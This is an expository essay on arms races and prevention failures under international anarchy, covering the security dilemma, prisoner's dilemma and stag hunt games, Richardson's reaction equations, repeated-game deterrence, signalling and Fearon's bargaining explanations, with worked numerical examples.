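# Arms races and coordination failures without a world government, and why prevention is hard to incentivise

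## What an arms race under anarchy is, and the games that describe it

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its arms because of what the other has or may have. France and Britain raced in warships from 1840 to 1866, as did Germany and Britain from 1898 to 1912, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons from 1946. Such races are expensive and may leave both sides no safer than before. Governments can often foresee this and still fail to stop. They also tend to spend too little on measures that would protect all of them from a shared disaster, and the two failures have much in common.

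The dates above come from a list of thirteen races in *Arms Races* (1958), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He defined a race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Many build-ups don't fit this definition. A government may buy weapons to help an industry or create jobs, and the United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without reacting to anyone. Huntington also thought the idea of a "general" race among many powers was a fallacy, because what looks like one is usually several two-sided quarrels. If he was right, two-player models leave out less than they seem to.

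His definition includes both purposes and fears, but they are very different reasons to arm. Two states may arm because they want the same province. They may also arm when neither wants anything the other has, only because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them, not that there is disorder. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) argues that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises because they cannot hand over final control of their conduct. It also points out that states under anarchy have produced arms control as well as arms races, and tariff truces as well as trade wars. Anarchy makes arms races possible, but it cannot by itself explain why one starts in one decade and not the next.

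John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) and explained how groups can end up competing for power even when none of them wants conquest. Groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. The cycle continues because no group ever feels entirely safe. Herz was writing about a world split between two atomic powers, but he thought the dilemma was as old as human society.

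Most scholars now use the version in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which says that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such a harmless option. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged Grey half right. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

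This blindness makes the dilemma worse. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation which thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A government that reasons this way, Jervis argued, will take every objection to its weapons as proof of the other side's bad intentions. Governments can also make the opposite mistake, as British leaders did in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who could be reassured. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) describes the resulting policy problem by distinguishing greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it with more military strength and resolve, but the same measures may increase an insecure state's fear, which caused the trouble.

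### A race that neither side can leave: the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes these two situations precisely. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. Payoffs cover everything a player cares about, so a state's payoffs include safety and influence as well as money. The central concept is the Nash equilibrium, introduced in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may also choose at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium need not be good for any player.

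The best-known example of a bad one is the prisoner's dilemma. It dates from early 1950, when the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story about two prisoners whom the police tempt to inform on each other. In the arms race version, each side can either restrain itself or arm, and the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

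| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, arming gives A 4 and restraint gives 3. If A expects B to arm, arming gives 1 and restraint gives 0. Arming is better by 1 in both cases, so A should arm whatever it expects B to do. The same reasoning applies to B. Nash showed that a choice can never be part of an equilibrium if some other choice is better whatever the other players do. Mutual arming is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each side 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both held back.

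Neither side can escape the arms race alone, because if it stops while the other continues, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. An agreement to stop would not help either, because if both sides showed restraint, each could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the agreement, and under anarchy no court would punish it.

### A race that trust could end: the stag hunt

Rousseau described hunters who have surrounded a stag. If all stay at their posts, they eat well, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing. Jervis read cooperating in the hunt as disarming and chasing the rabbit as arming. The payoffs differ only slightly from those in the previous table. Mutual restraint is now worth 4, and arming alone is worth 3.

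| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains itself, A prefers restraint (a payoff of 4 against 3), and if B arms, A prefers to arm (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, so the players can be stuck in mutual arming even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

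If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint gives A an average payoff of 4*p*. Arming gives 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* must be at least one half. The threshold is higher when being caught unarmed is worse. If the payoff for that outcome were −4 instead of 0, A would need to be at least five-sixths sure that B would hold back.

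Players in this game can easily come to doubt each other, even though they all have the same first choice. As Jervis noted, a hunter may fear that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot control himself, or distrusts some third member of the party, and voicing the suspicion spreads it. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjostrom (2004) found conditions under which even a small chance that the rival is a type that always arms makes a race certain. Because the game has two equilibria, writers can draw opposite lessons from the story. According to Oye, Rousseau told it to show that people without a government could cooperate for a while, and the theorist Kenneth Waltz used it to show that states could not.

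### Changing incentives or giving assurance

The remedy for an arms race depends on which game describes it. The prisoner's dilemma is a cooperation problem. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint to the race, but restraint is not an equilibrium because each side has a reason to break it. A stag hunt that ends in mutual arming is a coordination failure, since mutual restraint would hold if the players could reach it.

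In the stag hunt, an inspector who can show A that B has not armed solves A's problem, and Jervis recommended inspection for cases where each side is ready to hold back if it expects the other to. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A learns only from the same report that it can get 4 by arming, so the payoffs have to change. With the numbers above, a fine of anything over 1 on whoever arms would be enough, but under anarchy nobody can impose it. States have to look for substitutes, such as buying weapons that are of little use for attack, or relying on the fact that they will meet again and can retaliate later. Even a small change in payoffs can matter, since the two tables differ only in that 3 and 4 have changed places. Oye, following Jervis, described how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt when the gains from mutual restraint grow relative to the gains from exploiting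 the other side.

A third game, chicken, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides. Each would rather back down than have both stand firm, so each tries to convince the other that it will not yield.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game two governments are in, because both sides arm in a prisoner's dilemma and in a failed stag hunt. Governments rarely write down how they rank the outcomes, but Jervis found a ranking in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. In it, W. G. Nicholson reasoned that if Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would still have been spent. He concluded that Britain should build. He never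 considered the case in which neither did, an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis. Without that case, we can't tell which game Britain was in. If the advantage of building alone was worth the cost, it was a prisoner's dilemma. If not, it was a stag hunt, and a believable Russian promise to stay out of Seistan would have been enough reason for Britain not to build.

Wagner (1983) raised a more basic objection in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, arguing that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars use them to explain. Some rivals are in what Oye called deadlock, where at least one of them prefers the race to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to win. The rivals then have no common interest in restraint that trust or enforcement could help them realise. Oye, who took Wagner's objection seriously, advised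 checking for deadlock before asking why two states failed to cooperate. Downs concludes in *Arms Race* that historical races have followed different patterns of incentives, and that no single strategy suits them all.

### Prevention as a public good

Prevention here means spending or restraint now that lowers the chance or size of a later harm, not preventive war. Much of it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) notes that game theorists have usually modelled the supply of such goods, including infectious disease control and environmental protection, as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

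A textbook chapter, *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, describes a version of the game played with dollars. Four players may each put money into a pot, which is then doubled and shared equally among all four. Each dollar put in becomes two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to the giver. If each player starts with one dollar, each ends with $2 when all give and $1 when nobody does. A player who holds back while the other three give ends with $2.50, and one who gives alone ends with 50 cents. Free-riding, which means taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others, earns a player more than giving does, whatever the others do. A player's four outcomes rank in the same order as in the arms race, where the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

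An arms race and a failure of prevention can therefore have the same structure. Restraint in a race is itself a kind of prevention, since the state that holds back bears the disadvantage alone, while the lower risk of war benefits its rival too. A state that arms endangers the others, whereas a free-rider only withholds a benefit from them, but the incentives can be the same. The two problems also make each other worse. Money and skilled people used for prevention are not available for keeping up in the race, so a state that funds a shared safeguard alone falls behind while most of the benefit goes to others.

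Some prevention is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, however. If the pot paid out only when all four players gave, and was otherwise lost, a player who was sure of the other three would get $2 by giving and keep $1 by refusing. Assurance that the others would give would then be enough to make giving the better choice.

Rival firms can fall into the same traps, each cutting back on safety because its competitors might. But unlike states, firms are subject to a government, which can tax or fine conduct that would otherwise be too profitable and enforce contracts in its courts. If the firms answer to different governments, those governments may face the same problem among themselves.

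### What different kinds of evidence can show

Models show what follows from their assumptions, and simple models leave out a great deal. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, complained that prisoner's dilemma models don't let states use the weapons they build, and that other well-known models either give states no real choice or don't let arms accumulate. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which game people are playing, whereas nobody knows this about governments. But the players are individuals with small sums at stake.

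Statistics cover many real rivalries at once, but they make it hard to tell whether arms races cause wars or merely accompany them. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors counted five of his thirteen races as having ended in war. That count doesn't show how often the same pairs of states would have fought anyway. States that expect to fight each other also arm against each other, so some overlap between races and wars is to be expected, as the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021) points out. Case histories of treaties, and of the recent attempts to slow the development of artificial intelligence, can better show what decision makers feared and what they expected to gain. Nicholson's memorandum, including its omission of one option, is evidence of this kind.

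## Models of arming from reaction, repetition and fear

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt has no time in it. Real build-ups last for years, and each government sees something of what its rival has bought before it settles its own next budget. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, set out one of the earliest mathematical models of this process in 1919. In it, *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, and two equations give the speed at which each stock grows or shrinks:

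dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the equation for *x*, the term *ky* means that the country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax* means that the more arms a country already has, the harder it is to add more, because arms cost money and tire the public. The constant *g* stands for grievances that do not depend on the rival's arms, and it is negative if the country is content. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for the other country. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes *k* and *l* as mutual fear, and *a* and *b* as "internal brakes".

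If the fear coefficients *k* and *l* are 0.5, the brake coefficients *a* and *b* are 1, and the grievance terms *g* and *h* are 10, two disarmed countries start building at 10 a year. As their stocks grow, the brake increases faster than the fear, and both countries settle at 20, where fear adds 10 a year, grievance adds 10 and the brake takes away 20. If *k* and *l* are 1.2 instead, and both countries have the same stock *x*, each stock grows at a rate of 0.2*x* + 10 a year, which never falls to zero. Starting from nothing, each country has about 86 after five years, 320 after ten and 2,700 after twenty.

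The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Suppose one country adds a single unit and keeps it. Its rival eventually adds *k*/*a* units before its own brake stops it, and the first country responds with (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) more units. If that product is below 1, each response is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. The product is 0.25 in the stable example and 1.44 in the runaway one. Because the two reactions multiply, a country that reacts weakly can keep the race under control even if its rival reacts strongly. For example, if *k* is 2 but *l* is only 0.25, the product is 0.5.

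Grievances do not affect this condition, but if both countries scrapped all their arms and kept their grievances, they would at once start building again at the rates *g* and *h*. Richardson concluded that disarmament without satisfaction would not last. Contentment, represented by negative values of *g* and *h*, can prevent a race even when reactions are strong. With *k* and *l* at 1.2 and *g* and *h* at −10, two countries that each start with 60 units arm without limit, while two that each start with 40 disarm completely.

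States in Richardson's model do not make choices. As Fearon objected, they "react automatically". They cannot offer a truce, attack, or foresee that their purchases will alarm the rival. Richardson himself presented the equations as describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. Jervis was not surprised that the theory fits the years before the First World War well, since governments then reacted sharply to each other's arms increases. But the equations take the size of the reaction as given, so they cannot explain why governments reacted so sharply.

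### Restraint through the threat of retaliation

Governments that do think ahead may hold back from arming because they fear what a rival will do next. This can happen when two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (4 for arming alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual arming, 0 for holding back alone) repeatedly, with no known last round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. It is low for a government that expects to lose office soon or thinks the rivalry is about to end.

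Suppose both states hold back until one of them arms, and from then on both arm for ever. A state that keeps to this gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later period, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. The numerator is what a side gains by cheating in the first period, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from exploiting a trusting rival and from facing an armed one. The arrangement needs no court to enforce it, because once one side arms, the other's best reply is to arm too.

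This calculation assumes that each side sees cheating at once. If a state can hide it for three periods, it gets a payoff of 4 in each of them before the payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.69. If it can hide cheating for ten periods, δ must be at least about 0.90. The length of a period depends on how fast a rival can respond. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, suggested that if a state can answer a move within a week, the analyst should treat the race as one game a week. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year discounts it by only about 0.2% a week, so quick detection makes the condition very easy to meet.

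Even then, repetition only makes restraint possible. Two states that always arm are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by stopping alone. If δ is one half and both states hold back until the other arms, each gets a total of 6. If both always arm, each gets 2. If only one always arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, a comparison Jervis also made. The prospect of retaliation has turned a cooperation problem into a coordination problem, in which each state needs some reason to believe that the other will hold back unless provoked. If both know which round will be the last, restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Neither can be punished later for arming in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

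Downs and colleagues pointed out that uncertainty can produce an arms race between states that would not race if each knew the facts. They listed four sources of imperfect information: a rival may misrepresent its plans, intelligence may be poor, a government may misread its intelligence, and leaders may lack full control over their own forces. They used races of the 19th and 20th centuries that did not end in war to examine how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation cope with these problems.

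Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends restraint for good. If each year brings a 5% chance of a false alarm, restraint will collapse after 20 years on average, even if nobody cheats. The states could instead punish with a single period of mutual arming and then return to restraint, so that a false alarm would do only temporary damage. But this milder punishment deters only more patient governments. Cheating would gain a state 1 now and lose it 2 in the next period, so δ must be at least one half instead of one third.

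These models also leave out the use of the weapons, as Fearon complained. If three years of hidden building are enough to win a war, the victim will be unable to retaliate in the fourth. The size of the lead an attacker needs therefore matters as much as how soon a rival notices the buildup.

### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

Jervis built his account of the security dilemma around whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

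Jervis meant two things by an advantage for the offence. The first is that offsetting a dollar spent on attacking forces may take more than a dollar of defensive spending, which mainly affects arms races. The second is that, with the forces both sides already have, it may be better to strike than to wait, which mainly affects whether a crisis becomes a war. When defence costs less than the offence it offsets, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added. The rival's next step is smaller again, and the build-up levels off. This explains why Richardson's stability condition would hold. When offence has the advantage, states expect short and profitable wars, so they want large forces ready in peacetime, react before the evidence is clear, and look for allies in advance. Napoleon III expected to have time to bring Austria in on his side after his war with Prussia began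 in 1870. He did not, and other governments later took care to find allies before a war started.

A state's margin of safety matters for the same reason. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive falling behind for a time. Otherwise, it must act on suspicion. Some American officials opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

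Fearon quantified part of this argument in a model where two equal states choose whether to build arms, which accumulate, and either may attack at any time. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is tempting enough and arms are affordable, both states build one unit per period until neither could win by adding one more while the other added none. That takes one unit each if *m* is 3, two if it is 2, three if it is 1.5 and eleven if it is 1.1, and the number grows without limit as *m* approaches 1. It is also higher when a state can build more before its rival notices. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the arms in this model do some good, because they make attack pointless.

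Jervis's other question matters because a state that can buy purely defensive weapons can make itself safer without frightening anyone. His main nuclear example was the missile-carrying submarine. Its missiles were of little use against the other side's submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it needed for retaliation and ignore the other's total. Land-based missiles could destroy other land-based missiles, so neither side could ignore the other's programme. Combining the two questions gives four situations.

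| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Even peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first. Leaders before 1914 thought they lived in this world. | Arming still alarms others, but only mildly. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show what they are, and aggressors give warning, but attack may succeed. An example would be submarine missiles facing very effective anti-submarine weapons. | States can be safe without threatening anyone. Europe was in this position in the early 1900s, had its leaders understood the technology. |

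Europe before 1914 falls in opposite corners of Jervis's table, depending on whether it is classified by what governments believed or by the facts. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded governments that attacking worked, but machine guns and trenches had given the defence an overwhelming advantage. If the combatants had known this, Jervis argued, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. If beliefs can differ this much from the facts, a scholar who knows only the technology can't predict what governments will do. Jervis also conceded that navies and tactical air forces don't fit easily into his categories.

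Stronger defences may not reduce the number of weapons either. Downs and colleagues considered a defence that makes each of the rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival then gets less for its money, which is a reason to buy fewer weapons, but it needs more of them to do the same job. It may end up with fewer weapons, more, or the same number, depending on how sensitive it is to the cost.

### Whether fear or ambition drives arming

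The scheme above mainly covers states that want only to keep what they have. Realists, who explain world politics by the pursuit of power and security under anarchy, disagree about how well that describes great powers. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser think states usually seek security and restraint is often the best way to get it. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think anarchy pushes states to seek as much power as they can.

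Offensive and defensive realists are closer than their names suggest. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, point out that Mearsheimer also assumes that states mainly want to survive and can never be certain of each other's intentions. In his account, fear makes states ambitious and can, tragically, force conflict on states that would rather have peace. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, describe the disagreement as one about trust. Defensive realists think that two security-seeking states should find it fairly easy to cooperate once they recognise each other as such, and that uncertainty alone need not prevent this, whereas offensive realists think that fear of the other's intentions may stop even these states from cooperating.

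In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) emphasised that anarchy is constant while the severity of the security dilemma varies with technology and geography. A theory that derives constant competition from anarchy alone would therefore be wrong about the periods when cooperation is safe. He also allowed for greedy states, which want to expand even when they are secure, so his account does not rest on fear alone. As contrary evidence, he noted Fearon's argument that the frequency of war over broad historical periods does not match the predictions of offence-defence theories.

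The defensive realists' account was also incomplete. As Glaser observed, Jervis had described how suspicion grows without fully explaining how rational states could fall into the pattern. If a frightened state and a greedy one would both buy the same tanks, the purchase is not evidence of which kind of state the buyer is, and a rational rival should not think worse of it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied the missing explanation in 1997. Suppose the rival thinks there is some chance that the buyer already feels safe. Such a buyer would have no defensive reason to want more tanks, so the purchase becomes slightly better evidence of greed. The rival arms in response, and the buyer can reason about that purchase in the same way. Dean Acheson's view that no innocent nation could fear NATO was an extreme case of this reasoning, because he ruled out the possibility that a rival was merely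 frightened.

### How a few committed armers can make everyone arm

Rivals can hold back despite some suspicion, since restraint in the stag hunt required only a 50% chance that the other side would do the same. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that the trust must be mutual. If everyone knows that A is harmless but A doubts B, A will arm, and B, expecting this, will arm as well.

In that version a rival is either hostile or harmless. Baliga and Sjostrom showed that the outcome can be far worse when states differ by degrees. In their model, each of two states decides whether to buy a new weapon. Each state knows its own cost of buying the weapon, which may be political as well as financial, but knows only how likely each of its rival's possible costs is. If only one state arms, it gains an advantage and the other suffers a loss.

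Suppose the cost of arming is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the advantage of arming alone is worth 1, and the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival is 12. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, arming gives it (1 − *p*) × 1 minus its cost, and not arming gives it −12*p*. It should arm if its cost is no more than 1 + 11*p*. States with costs below 1, which make up 10% of the possible types, will arm whatever they expect. Every state can work this out, so each must put *p* at 10% or more. Any state with a cost up to 2.1 should then arm, and these states make up 21% of types. If 21% will arm, the limit rises to 3.31. Repeating this reasoning raises the share that arms from 10% to 21%, 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally 100%.

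In 81% of pairings, neither state is committed to arming and both would prefer mutual restraint. Both still arm, at an average cost of 5.5 each, and neither gains an advantage. If the advantage from arming alone is worth only 0.1, 1% of types are committed to arming. The same reasoning still leads every type to arm, but it takes eighteen steps instead of eight.

The chain can break if states with low costs are rare enough. Baliga and Sjostrom's multiplier condition states exactly when it cannot break. For every cost *c*, the share of types with costs below *c*, multiplied by the loss from staying unarmed against an armed rival, must be at least *c*. Evenly spread costs meet the condition here because the loss, 12, is greater than the highest cost, 10. But if the share of types with costs below *c* is (*c*/10)², most costs are high and the condition fails. Then 1% of types are committed, the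 next step adds very few others, and arming stops spreading at about 1.3% of types. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. In this model, leaders arm because they understand the spiral perfectly. The result requires each leader to follow a long chain of reasoning and trust the other to follow it too, which is a demanding assumption about real governments. Each side must also be uncertain about the other's costs. If one state's costs were public knowledge, the chain of reasoning would not start.

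Later work by the same economists limits how far such results apply. Baliga and Sjostrom (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that a state has more reason to be tough if it expects its rival to be tough, provided that conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting a tough rival gives it less reason to be tough.

### Talk before play

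Baliga and Sjostrom found that messages between rival states can be useful even though sending them carries no penalty and every state has a reason to sound peaceful. Each state in the model wants its rival to hold back, whatever its own plans.

In the model, each state announces that it is a hawk or a dove before it decides whether to arm. In equilibrium, states with middling costs of arming say they are hawks. The great majority of states have high costs and say they are doves. The toughest states, which have the lowest costs, lie and say they are doves too. If both states say hawk, neither arms. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, high-cost states don't arm but the toughest states do.

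Each group has a reason to send the message it does. The toughest states intend to arm anyway and want an unarmed victim, so they pose as doves. High-cost states call themselves doves because calling themselves hawks would draw them into more arms races. States in the middle mostly want to match the other side, and calling themselves hawks lets them find out what it will do. By identifying themselves, they also protect the others, because fear of the toughest states had spread to the rest through them. Once they have done so, a state that calls itself a dove is either peaceful or, more rarely, very tough.

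Talk helps more when committed armers are rarer. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, a loss of 12 and 1% of types committed, the model's equations imply that both sides hold back about 63% of the time, whereas without talk they never do. In about 24% of cases, a tough state arms alone against one that trusted it, and in the remaining 12% or so both arm. If only 0.1% are committed, mutual restraint rises to about 85%. If 10% are, as in the first example, this equilibrium does not exist. Some exploitation is unavoidable because talk cannot make the toughest states reveal themselves. Both sides may also ignore what the other says, and then both arm as they would without talk.

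The two economists compared these roles with real diplomacy. Before the First World War, Britain sincerely proposed a pause in naval building, and Germany refused. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval accord with Britain that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan first denounced the Soviet Union and later reached arms agreements with it. These cases illustrate the roles, but they can't show how often the model is right.

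Talk may also fail if states are unsure about something other than each other's preferences. Acharya and Ramsay studied two states that each receive a slightly inaccurate reading of whether military technology favours attack. If it does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, they are in a stag hunt. A state arms if its reading clearly shows a prisoner's dilemma. It also arms if its reading is just on the safe side, because its rival may have had a worse one. A state with a somewhat better reading then has to consider that its rival may be arming for that reason, and the same reasoning applies to each better reading in turn. In their main examples, if a state will hold back only when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, both arm however favourable the readings are. This can happen even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other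 is certain. Acharya and Ramsay also found that messages from one side never help in this setting if that side has a limited number to choose from, and that messages from both sides often do not help either.

### Gestures that carry a risk

If promises are too easy to make to be convincing, a state can try to show that it is trustworthy by doing something that would harm it if its rival turned out to be hostile. Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The main requirement is that a trustworthy state be more willing than an untrustworthy one to take a risk for mutual restraint.

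For example, two states may each be either trustworthy, with stag hunt payoffs (4 for mutual restraint and 3 for arming alone), or untrustworthy, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3 for mutual restraint and 4 for arming alone). Either type gets 1 from mutual arming and 0 from holding back alone. Each state thinks there is only a 25% chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round both would arm, since even a trustworthy state would hold back only if that chance were at least 50%.

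Now suppose the two states play twice, each sees the other's first move, and both expect trustworthy states to hold back at first and untrustworthy ones to arm. A trustworthy state that holds back gets 1 on average in the first round. In the second, it holds back again if its rival did and arms otherwise, which gives it 1.75 on average and a total of 2.75. If it armed at the start, it would get 1.5 and then only 1, because its rival would no longer trust it. It therefore prefers to hold back, since arming would give a total of only 2.5. An untrustworthy state prefers to arm at once, which gives it 2.75, because holding back first to exploit its rival later would give it 2.5. Each state's first move therefore reveals its type.

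The gesture must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it. In this example, that means the first round must matter between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as the second. Kydd used the theory to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments with effects in the direction Kydd predicted.

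This is a serious answer to offensive realists, because it gives peaceful states a way to identify each other even when they start with little trust. It works less well where a single unguarded move could be fatal, because the state that makes it might not survive to benefit. Governments also can't always find a concession of the right size.

A rival may also mistake restraint for arming. In a single round of the same stag hunt, if a peaceful state moves first and knows that its rival will see the move correctly, holding back is worthwhile even if the state puts the chance of a hostile rival as high as 75%. A 10% risk that a friendly rival will misread the move lowers that limit only to about 72%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that over many rounds such errors can do lasting damage, depending on who knows about them. If both sides can see that a misreading has occurred, the peaceful state can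 try again, and two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other. If only the side that misread the move knows what it saw, it arms in response, and the other side takes this as hostility. Both may then keep arming permanently, because neither does anything that could change the other's mind.

Kydd concluded from a single-round model that tragic conflicts between security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold over time, since such conflicts can remain likely even when each misreading is very rare. But the states in their model care only about the current round, and a more patient state might accept a short-term loss to find out whether its enemy was ever hostile.

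## Models of why states that would gain from a deal keep arming

In the models above, states can arm or hold back, but they cannot bargain over their disputes. Real governments can offer territory, trade or recognition in return for restraint. By the CIA's figures, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of global output. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this spending as puzzling as war. Arms help a state get its way in disputes, but if two governments can foresee how an arms race would change their bargaining strength, they could agree at once to the settlement the race would lead to and save the money.

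Suppose two states share territory worth 100 equally, and a race would cost each of them 5 and let the stronger one insist on 60. Racing would give the stronger state 55 after costs and its rival 35. If neither armed and the split stayed equal, the stronger state would get only 50, so it prefers the race, and the two seem to be in what Oye called deadlock. But if the rival hands over 7 and neither arms, they end with 57 and 43, both more than the race would give them.

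Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, had made the same argument about fighting. Suppose A would have a 60% chance of winning a war over a territory worth 100, and the war would destroy 20% of its value. Fighting is worth 48 to A on average and 32 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting. The width of that range equals the 20 that fighting would destroy, so some bargain exists whenever fighting would destroy any of the value.

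Fearon concluded that anarchy alone does not explain war. Without a court, nothing stops a state from attacking, but that does not explain why it fails to find a less damaging settlement. He thought essentially two things could keep rational governments from finding one. They may have private information and reason to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

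### Hidden strength and shifting power

Private information can also lead to war. Suppose B does not know how strong A is. If A is weak, it has a 40% chance of winning and fighting is worth 32 to it. If A is strong, it has a 70% chance and fighting is worth 56. B can guarantee peace by offering 56, which leaves it with 44. If B offers only 32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 68, but a strong A fights and B can expect 24. The low offer is better for B on average if B thinks the chance that A is strong is below about 55%. If B thinks the chance is 25%, B makes the low offer and accepts a one in four risk of war. A cannot remove this risk by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would announce the same thing.

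This explanation fits short wars better than long ones, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Powell (2006) noted in *War as a Commitment Problem* that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side hides anything. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. War would destroy 20% of the remaining value, and the winner would take the rest. A would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 128 to A (80% of 160). If A waits, B can give it at most 100 this year, and next year B will concede only 16, since that is all A could then expect from fighting (20% of 80). Waiting is worth at most 116, so A attacks. Both states would prefer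 a deal that gave A 70 each year, but B would have every reason to break it in the second year.

The size of the shift matters. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, B would have to concede 40 next year, and A could get up to 140 by waiting. Powell (2004) found the same combination of limited resources, unenforceable promises of future payment and a rapidly changing situation in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. His later article extended the argument to surprise attacks and to bargaining over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

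### What armed peace costs

States can lose a great deal under anarchy without ever fighting. In Fearon's models of arming, even patient states must keep enough weapons to make a sudden attack pointless. He argued in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) that the usual comparison with a repeated prisoner's dilemma understates the losses from anarchy, because patient states in that game need no arms at all.

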